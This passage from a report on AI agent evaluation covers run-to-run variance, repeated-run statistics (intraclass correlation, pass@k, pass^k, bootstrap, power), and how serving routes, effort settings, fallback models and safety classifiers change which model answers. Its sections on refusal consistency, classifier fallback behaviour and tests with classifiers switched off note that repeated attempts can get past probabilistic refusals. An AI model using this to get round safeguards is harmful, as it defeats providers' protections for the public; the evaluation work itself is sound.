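The position of the first different token is also a limited measure, because two runs that differ at the fifth token may be expressing the same plan in other words, and many runs that diverge this early still end with the same result. The Django example shows that an early difference can decide the outcome, but the study doesn't measure how often that happens. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because differences have more time to build up. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing short tasks with long ones.

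### Stable averages and unstable tasks

The KTH models are weaker than the leading models of 2026. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether a stronger agent's results also vary. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher for agents that complete levels in few moves compared with human players. The model had written its own harness, which the researchers left unchanged and evaluated ten times on the same 20 games.

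The mean score was 48.53, with a standard deviation of 3.99 and a range from 43.38 to 55.37. The original evaluation, the only one in the main study, scored 53.56, about five points above the mean. The researchers checked their scores partly by replaying the recorded moves, which suggests that the games respond the same way to the same moves and that the variation came from the model or the harness.

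These results come from a single harness, which Lehmann and Vahdati chose after seeing them. OpenAI may have changed something on its servers between the first evaluation in August and the other nine in September, but that can't explain much of the spread, because the nine later evaluations alone have a standard deviation of 3.79.

Scores on single games varied far more than the average score did. The standard deviation over the ten evaluations was 18.78 points for the median game and 30.76 for the least stable. When the results of 20 games vary independently, lucky results in some tend to cancel unlucky results in others, so the standard deviation of the average is that of one game divided by √20, or about 4.5. Dividing 18.78 by 4.5 gives 4.2, close to the 3.99 observed for the average.

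AgentLens found the same pattern. Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model they chose for its moderate ability, five times on 16 coding scenarios. Each scenario had two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, for a total of 32 test points. The overall quality index had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But when success was determined by formal checks such as automated tests, half of the test points changed outcome between repeats.

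| Repeats passed, out of five | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

The index looks stable partly because it averages six scores, five from a model acting as judge and one from the formal checks. A six-point change in the share of passed checks therefore moves the index by only one point. Even so, the checks accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. Podivilov and colleagues take the small standard deviation as a sign that 32 points are enough for a stable test. That is fair for ranking agents by the index, but in about half of the scenarios, a developer could not rely on one run to learn whether the agent can handle that scenario.

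In general, if task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the tasks are independent, the variance of the average score over N tasks is

Var = (1 / N²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose one agent always solves the same 250 of 500 tasks, while another has an even chance of solving each one. Both average 50%. The first agent's score never changes, and the second's has a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points, even though its results will differ on about 250 tasks between any two runs.

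Real agents fall between these extremes. In R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. But over five runs per task, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% in only some runs, and 47.1% never. Similarly, a steady refusal rate of 20% could mean that the model refuses the same fifth of the tasks every time or that it refuses each task about 20% of the time.

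### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted each task five times on two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that need web browsing and work with files, and a checked set of 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. The measure of consistency for a task is

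(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four out of five agree and 0.04 if three do. The average over all tasks gives the agent's score. By this formula, GLM-5.1's repeats in AgentLens would score 0.59.

Consistency was low for all models. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years the models span, but consistency did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page, by the same team, suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The amount of text and computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

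The comparison between old and new models needs some care because the test conditions were not quite the same. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but had to leave reasoning models at their default settings. Many of the newer models may therefore have had a source of randomness that the older ones lacked. The KTH results suggest that this matters little, and reasoning models were generally more reliable overall in the Princeton tests.

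The formula also favours weak agents, because it counts consistent failure as consistency. An agent that solves 5% of tasks can't score below 0.81 in the long run, however its successes are spread, whereas one that solves half of them could score close to 0. This may partly explain why small models did so well.

Mustahsan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question and calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in the results that comes from some questions being harder than others. The rest is variation between runs of the same question, so a higher value means a more consistent agent. GPT-5 had the higher value at all three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, the intraclass correlation was 0.629 for GPT-5 and 0.304 for GPT-4o, and accuracy was 44.2% and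 6.6% respectively.

The two teams disagree partly because they measure different things. On the hardest GAIA questions, the Princeton formula would give GPT-4o about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.63, the reverse of their order by intraclass correlation. GPT-4o fails most of these questions in every run, which raises its score under the Princeton formula, but its few successes are scattered across runs, which lowers its intraclass correlation. GPT-5 gets far more questions right, but it also has more questions that it gets right in some runs and wrong in others. Someone who relies on a single run is clearly better off with GPT-5, but can be less certain whether it will get a given question right.

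## Statistics for repeated runs

The variance formula in the 500-task example assumes one run per task and treats the tasks as fixed. A more general version accounts for repeated runs and for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose one configuration attempts each of N tasks K times. Task i has a success probability pᵢ, which depends on both the task and the configuration. The score is the share of all runs that succeed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derive the score's variance in the same way. Both assume that the tasks are drawn independently from a large population of tasks and that runs of the same task do not influence each other.

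With the tasks held fixed, the earlier formula gives the variance for one run per task, and averaging K runs of each task divides that variance by K. The expected variance is then E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(NK), where E is the average over the population of tasks.

Now suppose that K is so large that the tester knows every pᵢ exactly. The score is then the mean of N known numbers, but a different draw of N tasks would have a different mean. The variance of that mean is Var(pᵢ)/N. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

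Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(NK)

The first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from differences between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but running each task more times shrinks only the second.

### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

Whether the first term matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know if a new version of an agent does better on the same 500 tasks needs only the second term, and can make it as small as they like by adding runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter. Someone who wants to claim that an agent is good at fixing software in general is treating the 500 tasks as a sample and needs both terms.

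Wang also shows why repeated runs can't replace the first term. Suppose two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Their scores don't vary between runs, but with a different set of 100 questions, either score could easily change by five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that one model is better. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, for publishing confidence intervals that reflect only variation between runs.

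The objection to using both terms is that nobody draws benchmark tasks at random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles. They call the wider population of tasks an idealisation and report results with and without that assumption. Milletarì and Kundu make a similar concession and add that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The first term therefore covers chance variation in which tasks are drawn, but not bias in how the benchmark's makers chose them.

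### A worked example

In the KTH experiment, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between rounds. Each round was one run of the same tasks, so this standard deviation reflects only the second term with K = 1:

E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

A single run of a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.344, so the total variance of its outcome is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. Subtracting the within-task variance leaves about 0.11 for the between-task variance, Var(pᵢ), so the two are about equal. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the score, depends on the number of runs as follows.

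| Runs per task | Standard error, same 500 tasks | Standard error, tasks as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

Running each task ten times costs ten times as much as running it once. It cuts the error by two thirds when the aim is to measure performance on these 500 tasks, but by only a quarter when the aim is to generalise to other tasks.

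The split is only approximate because ten round totals are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The usual 95% interval would run from about 1.0 point to more than 2.1 points, which is the largest standard deviation possible with this score if runs are independent. Wang recommends computing the variance within each task and averaging over tasks, which gives a much more precise estimate from the same runs. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs each, the variance estimate from round totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from task-level results. Testers should therefore keep the outcome of every run, not only each round's total.

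Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce within-task variance, because the variance may simply move into the between-task term. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-task variance falls to zero, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, so a single run is as uncertain as before, and repeating it no longer helps. Wang found much the same when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The noise was divided differently at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the total stayed about the same.

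### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan and colleagues used to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5, is the between-task share of the variance of a single run:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)])

ρ is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, ρ is about 0.11/0.23, or 0.5. Wang's data suggest that this value is common, since a simple distribution of success rates that implies a ρ of exactly 0.5 fits many benchmarks well. Zhou and colleagues found higher values, with a median of 0.74 across 14 models. Their models wrote a single answer without tools at a fairly low temperature, and on average 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

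ρ depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so a low ρ does not always mean that the agent is erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding facts across several documents, 64 times each. GPT-5 with web search got 77% right with a ρ of 0.50, while GPT-4o with web search got 64% right with a ρ of 0.74. GPT-5's within-task variance was higher (0.09 against 0.06), which partly supports their interpretation that a more capable agent can be less stable. But GPT-5's between-task variance was about half of GPT-4o's (0.09 against 0.17) because most of the questions were easy for it, and this alone would have lowered ρ. Reporting the two variances separately avoids this ambiguity.

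Mustahsan and colleagues also advise 8 to 16 runs per task for a stable estimate of ρ, and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. Most of that decline probably comes from their formula. It treats the variance of the observed task averages as between-task variance, but that variance also includes run-to-run noise equal to E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/K. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, this error alone would produce estimates of 0.69 after two runs, 0.66 after four and 0.64 after eight, which match the published values.

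Zhou and colleagues subtract the leftover noise, which makes two or three runs per task enough for a usable but rough first estimate of both variances. When they estimated ρ from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the other half, the typical error was about 0.1.

### pass@k and pass^k

The average score, also known as pass@1, doesn't show whether an agent's successes are concentrated on the same tasks. Two other measures do. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If task i succeeded in cᵢ of its K runs, the standard estimators for any k up to K are

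pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(K − cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and zero if b is larger than a. The second formula counts all possible sets of k runs and finds the share that contains only successes. With six successes in ten runs, 6 of the 252 possible sets of five are all successes, so the task contributes 2.4% to pass^5.

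Estimating pᵢ by cᵢ/K and raising it to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because overestimates of pᵢ raise the result more than equal underestimates lower it. This simpler method gives 7.8% for this task. For a task with a true success rate of one half and 20 runs, it averages 4.8% for pass^5, when the correct value is 3.1%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business agents with 507 tasks and 20 runs each, reports both this estimate and the standard one.

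Bjarnason and colleagues report all three measures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | How often does at least one of five attempts succeed? |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | How often do all five attempts succeed? |

The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass@5 or pass^5. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success probabilities vary across tasks, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate to the power k. Real agents find some tasks easier than others, so retries rescue fewer tasks than the average rate suggests, but repeated success is more common.

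pass@k is the right measure for someone who can retry and can recognise a correct result, for example a programmer with a good set of automated tests. Without such a check, having one correct answer among five is not much use. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced TAU-bench, proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent must handle the same kind of request correctly every time. A company that wants to run an agent unsupervised should therefore look at pass^k, and a user who will try once should look at pass@1. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so even this much stronger agent solved only about half of the tasks every time.

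Both measures apply to refusals too. Two models could each refuse 90% of runs on a set of hazardous requests but differ in which runs they refuse. If one always refuses the same 90% of requests, five attempts at each request succeed on only 10% of them. If the other has a 90% chance of refusing each request on every run, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds on 41% of requests. A test with a single run per request can't distinguish these models.

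pass^k is also very sensitive to how testers classify errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts crashes and interface errors as failed runs. If such errors hit 2% of runs at random, they lower the average score by a factor of 0.98, but pass^20 by a factor of 0.67.

### Why pooling runs gives the wrong interval

Treating the 5,000 results from ten runs on each of 500 tasks as if they came from 5,000 separate tasks understates the standard error for generalising to new tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.7 points when n is 5,000. The correct figure is 1.6 points, so a confidence interval based on the pooled results is less than half as wide as it should be.

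Pooling fails because ten runs of one task share the same difficulty. If the agent lacks a skill that the task requires, the tenth failure adds almost no information to the first nine. Pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, known as the *design effect*. For DeepSWE-preview this is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 5,000 runs give about as much information as single runs on 900 different tasks. For the fixed set of 500 tasks, pooling instead makes the interval about 40% too wide, because it treats stable differences in difficulty as noise.

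Zhou and colleagues measured both errors using 16 models, 99 problems and five runs per problem. The pooled interval was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. In simulated data, pooled 95% intervals contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

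In a paper about repeated runs, Mustahsan and colleagues mistakenly recommend the pooled formula for the standard error, though a later equation in the paper has the correct split. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, the pooled formula would give an interval of about ±1.4 points around the score of 22.7%. Their table has ±8.7 points, so they evidently used a better method for the results than the one they recommend.

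### Resampling by task

A *bootstrap* produces a correct interval by creating many artificial benchmarks from the data and observing how much the score varies between them. The important point is to draw whole tasks and not single runs:

1. Draw N tasks at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all K runs of each drawn task together.
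3. Compute the score on this artificial benchmark.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, such intervals contained the true population average in 93.5% to 94.8% of cases. Their preferred version also redraws the K runs within each task, which counts part of the run-to-run noise twice. This widened their intervals by less than 5% but could matter more for agents with few runs and a lower ρ. A tester comparing two configurations should use the same draw of tasks for both.

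Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, because the standard deviation of the N task averages, divided by √N, is a good estimate of the standard error. The bootstrap is more useful for measures with less convenient formulas, such as pass^k. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, calculates standard errors that account for repeated runs.

When only the fixed tasks matter, the tester keeps every task and estimates the within-task term directly:

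Var(score) ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (K − 1)

where p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate on task i. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K corrects for the fact that observed rates from a few runs look more extreme than the true ones. The formula needs at least two runs per task.

Tasks can also be related to each other. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one. A benchmark with several tasks from the same software project may have the same problem, and the remedy is to draw whole projects instead of single tasks.

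### More runs or more tasks

A tester with a fixed number of runs and plenty of tasks can minimise the variance by spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible. In the variance formula, the first term falls as the number of tasks, N, grows, while the second depends only on the total number of runs, NK. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

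New tasks also cost money, however, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues include this cost and find that the best number of runs per task is

K* = √( (E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / Var(pᵢ)) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

For DeepSWE-preview, the two variances are about equal, so five runs per task are best if a new task costs 25 times as much as a run. On the LeetCode problems, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate the two variances, which is impossible with a single run per task.

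Wang's advice differs because it concerns comparisons between two models on the same tasks, where averaging over repeated runs can greatly improve a test. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so if the tester subtracts the two results task by task, much of the between-task variance cancels. Run-to-run noise does not cancel, so it makes up most of the variance that remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the tester ignores the pairing and uses one run. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Repeated runs therefore help much more when the tester is comparing two models than when measuring a single score.

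### How many runs a comparison needs

A *power calculation* estimates how much data a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues do this for two configurations on the same fixed tasks. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ the true difference, the number of runs per task for each configuration is

K ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

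The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 accounts for variation in both configurations. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, the result is 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, so each configuration needs nine runs per task. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
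|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These values of σ are the lowest, median and highest in the KTH experiment. With the median σ and the usual three runs, a tester can expect to detect differences of about 3.4 points or more. The formula requires a known σ, so testers should first estimate it in a pilot.

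Nine runs are enough only for a claim about the same 500 tasks. If the tasks are meant to represent a larger population, some between-task variance remains even after pairing, and more runs don't reduce it. Suppose both configurations have a between-task variance of 0.11, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The variance of the task-by-task difference is then 2 × 0.11 × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.045. With 500 tasks, the smallest difference a test could detect with 80% power is about 2.7 points, even with unlimited runs. A tester could therefore establish a two-point gain on the benchmark but still lack good evidence that it extends to similar tasks.

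Miller's version of the calculation includes both parts. In an example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another example, with no run-to-run noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Wang points out that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100.

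### When an event never occurs

The methods above fail to measure uncertainty when the event of interest does not occur in any run. If a model refuses in none of the runs, for example, the observed refusal rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. The bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero, because every artificial benchmark contains zero refusals.

An exact calculation still works. If the true refusal rate is r, the probability of seeing no refusal in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the data at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

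r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a refusal | Refusal rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. Three runs per task, as in the cobratoxin test, can miss a refusal that would occur in more than half of runs. The same bounds apply to failures, so an agent that succeeds in all ten runs could still have a failure rate as high as 26%.

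The conclusions a tester can draw from 300 runs depend on how the runs are distributed across tasks. If all 300 are runs of one task, the 1% bound applies only to that task. If they are three runs on each of 100 tasks, the bound applies to the average refusal rate over those tasks, and any single task could still have a refusal rate of up to 63%. For the larger population that the 100 tasks represent, the safe bound is 3%. In the worst case, the model always refuses some tasks and never refuses the rest, so repeating a task adds no information.

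## What counts as the same model

A comparison between harnesses only works if the model stays the same, and a matching product name does not guarantee that. For example, some of the answers in the published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Different names can also refer to the same underlying model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use.

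Two runs count as tests of the same model only if several conditions match, including the serving route and the safeguards. These affect the answers that a tester attributes to the model, though they are not part of the trained model itself.

| What must match | What an outside evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Dated version or weights | The files themselves if the model is downloadable, otherwise only the identifier that the service returns |
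| Reasoning effort | The level requested and, roughly, the amount of reasoning that comes back |
| Sampling settings | The values sent, but usually not whether the server applied them |
| Serving company and route | The address that the harness calls, but not the hardware and software behind it |
| Output limit | The limit requested, and whether answers stop short of it |
| Safeguards and fallback models | Reported blocks and, on some services, which model answered, but not how strict the filters are |

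### Version and settings

The usual evidence of a hosted model's version is the identifier in each response. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* logged it for every call, and it always matched the expected model. This check catches simple mix-ups, but the identifier could stay the same if the company served a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, notes that methods for detecting quantisation exist. They require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the company's software and control over settings such as the seed. Outsiders can't use these methods on a closed model because they have no local copy of it.

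Reasoning effort can change results so much that Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting of a model as a separate entry on its Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks. But a model may not run at the effort level requested. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* requested medium effort from all eight of its models, but GLM-5.3's provider defines only low, high and max. The service accepted "medium" without an error, and a probe found that the reasoning was about as long as at the high setting. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter, which routes requests to model providers, failed to pass the correct effort setting to Amazon Bedrock for the open-weight model GPT-OSS, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Testers can catch such errors by running a few tasks at two levels and comparing the length of the reasoning.

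Ignoring effort settings can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* compared its results with each model's highest entry on the Intelligence Index, regardless of effort setting. GLM-5.3 came third of the eight models on the index but last in the study when the prompt gave only the role and the task. The researchers acknowledge that part of this disagreement could come from comparing different effort settings under the same model name.

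Sampling settings can easily differ between tests by accident. Epoch AI looked at four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. GPT-OSS's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, so the settings may have had little effect in this case. An evaluator who uses the provider's default temperature, as *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* did, may change it unknowingly by switching providers.

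Output limits matter most for models that reason at length. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and several companies set lower limits. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows reasoning models the maximum output that their developers disclose, and allows other models 16,384 tokens. This rule is fair to each model, but a company may enforce a different limit from the one it advertises.

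### Differences between serving companies

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and the same model can score very differently depending on the host. In December 2025 Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, on a test where random guessing would score 25%.

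All the faults Epoch AI describes could occur even if the model weights were identical. Mancer rejected requests because of rate limits, and both Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or truncated answers before reaching the token limit. Other companies, including SiliconFlow and Cerebras, cut answers off because their real limits were lower than advertised.

The size of the gap also depends on how Epoch AI scored errors. It retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do for its published leaderboard. The gap therefore shows how well each company delivered the model during the test, and it would probably be smaller among completed answers. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and does not publish results affected by persistent failures. This deals with rate limits, but a truncated answer can look like a normal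 response, and it won't be retried if it triggers no error.

Results can vary even when the same company serves the model, so naming the company is not enough either. Fireworks did well through its own API, but when requests reached it through OpenRouter, Epoch AI saw rate-limit errors and empty or truncated answers. The interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a model developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on TAU-bench between its own API format and the standard one that most services support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures come from companies that want customers to use their preferred interface.

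These measurements are almost a year old, and the ranking of companies has probably changed. Epoch AI found that companies served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and says that bugs are common at release and get fixed over time. But similar faults still occurred in 2026, when Podivilov and colleagues blamed OpenRouter for garbling Kimi K2.6's tool calls. The developer's own API is a sensible reference for spotting such faults, although evaluators with private test questions may prefer a host with better data security.

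### When a harness needs its own route

A tester who changes the harness may also have to change the serving route. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* measures how well an agent in charge handles material from its subordinates. The study ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses, PI and Codex. PI reached the model through the researchers' gateway, a server that passes requests on to the provider. The gateway removed the tool that Codex uses to run commands, so the Codex runs went to OpenAI's own endpoint instead, under the same model name. The comparison therefore changed both the harness and the serving route.

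Codex scored 0.03 higher than PI with a plain prompt and 0.03 lower with a prompt that spelled out the agent's duties. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The harness may still have had an effect, because the route could have offset it.

Repeat runs in PI on the same cases scored 0.08 higher than the original runs with the plain prompt and 0.12 higher with the longer one. Rerunning PI therefore changed the score more than switching to Codex did. The increase could be due to chance, or the provider could have changed how it served the model. The researchers conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the harness from run-to-run variation for this model.

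Running PI on OpenAI's endpoint as well would have helped, if the endpoint accepts it. Comparing PI's results on the two routes would measure the effect of the route, and comparing PI with Codex on OpenAI's endpoint would measure the effect of the harness. The study's other harness comparison doesn't have this problem, because both harnesses called DeepSeek's official API.

### Fallback models

One entry on the Artificial Analysis index is named "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the reasoning effort. The fallback is a second model that can take over when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers (filters) declines a request. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists two permitted fallbacks for Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but the entry's name does not show which one Artificial Analysis used. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis used Opus 4.8, which took over in about 8% of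 the index's tasks.

The fallback model may answer only part of a run. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier may stop an answer partway through. If the harness receives the text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Otherwise, it starts the answer again. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the fallback model. If the classifier stops an answer at step 5 of a 50-step agent run, the fallback model could therefore also handle the remaining 45 steps, even if nothing in them would have triggered the classifier.

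The harness affects how often this happens:

- Anthropic recognises a conversation by its earlier text. A harness that shortens or rewrites the context will probably send the next step back to the original model.
- The fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool. If a harness starts subagents in this way, they may refuse where the main agent falls back.
- *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, the same flag led to a refusal unless the evaluator had turned fallback on.

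Even with the same harness, the model that answers can differ between runs. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's service returns the first model's refusal instead. Which model answers can also depend on the service used to reach it, because Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can request a fallback only on Anthropic's own API. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that Inspect ignores the setting on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

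The effect of a fallback model on a score depends heavily on the tasks. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 as fallback and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on the company's overall index hardly changed (75.14% with the fallback, 74.92% without), but the score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers mostly flagged science questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest, so this gap doesn't measure the difference between the two models.

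Fallback can also make two models look more alike. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by more than 7 points, although Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. On those questions both scores mostly reflect Opus 4.8, so nearly all of the lead must come from the other 91%.

Fallback is easier to check for than most of the other differences. Anthropic's API names the model that produced each answer and lists every attempt, and Inspect counts the fallbacks in each task. Claude Code also recorded the switch, but in a separate log entry that evaluators had to search for.

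A later test may still use a different fallback under the same label. Anthropic's default setting chooses the fallback by the type of risk, and its recommendations can change. UK AISI lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic also lists Opus 5, so the options have probably changed already. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by naming the fallback model in the request.

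### Tests with safeguards switched off

An evaluator who wants to measure the model alone can ask the provider to switch off its classifiers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Such a test shows how the model behaves without the classifiers, including how often it refuses by itself. It helps evaluators judge the harm that could follow if someone bypassed the classifiers or if the provider gave selected customers access without them.

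A test of a pre-release model with its filters removed doesn't show how often the released product would behave in the same way. The developer may train the model further before release, and the public version will have filters. A simple block rate isn't enough to work out the effect of those filters, because an agent makes many requests in one run. If a filter flagged 2% of steps at random and each flag ended the run, it would stop 64% of runs with 50 steps. But real flags are not random, and a filter might stop every dangerous run at its first harmful step, or miss all of them because each step looks harmless by itself. Only a test of the released product with its filters on can show how often it behaves in the same way.

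*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. That is a good reason not to present it as the product's score, but the test is still just as useful for assessing the model. The article also notes that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score with classifiers on may soon be out of date. Outside evaluators can't see such changes directly. They also have to rely on the provider's assurance that the relevant filters are off, because a run without blocks may only mean that nothing in it triggered them.

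## How a harness changes what the same model achieves

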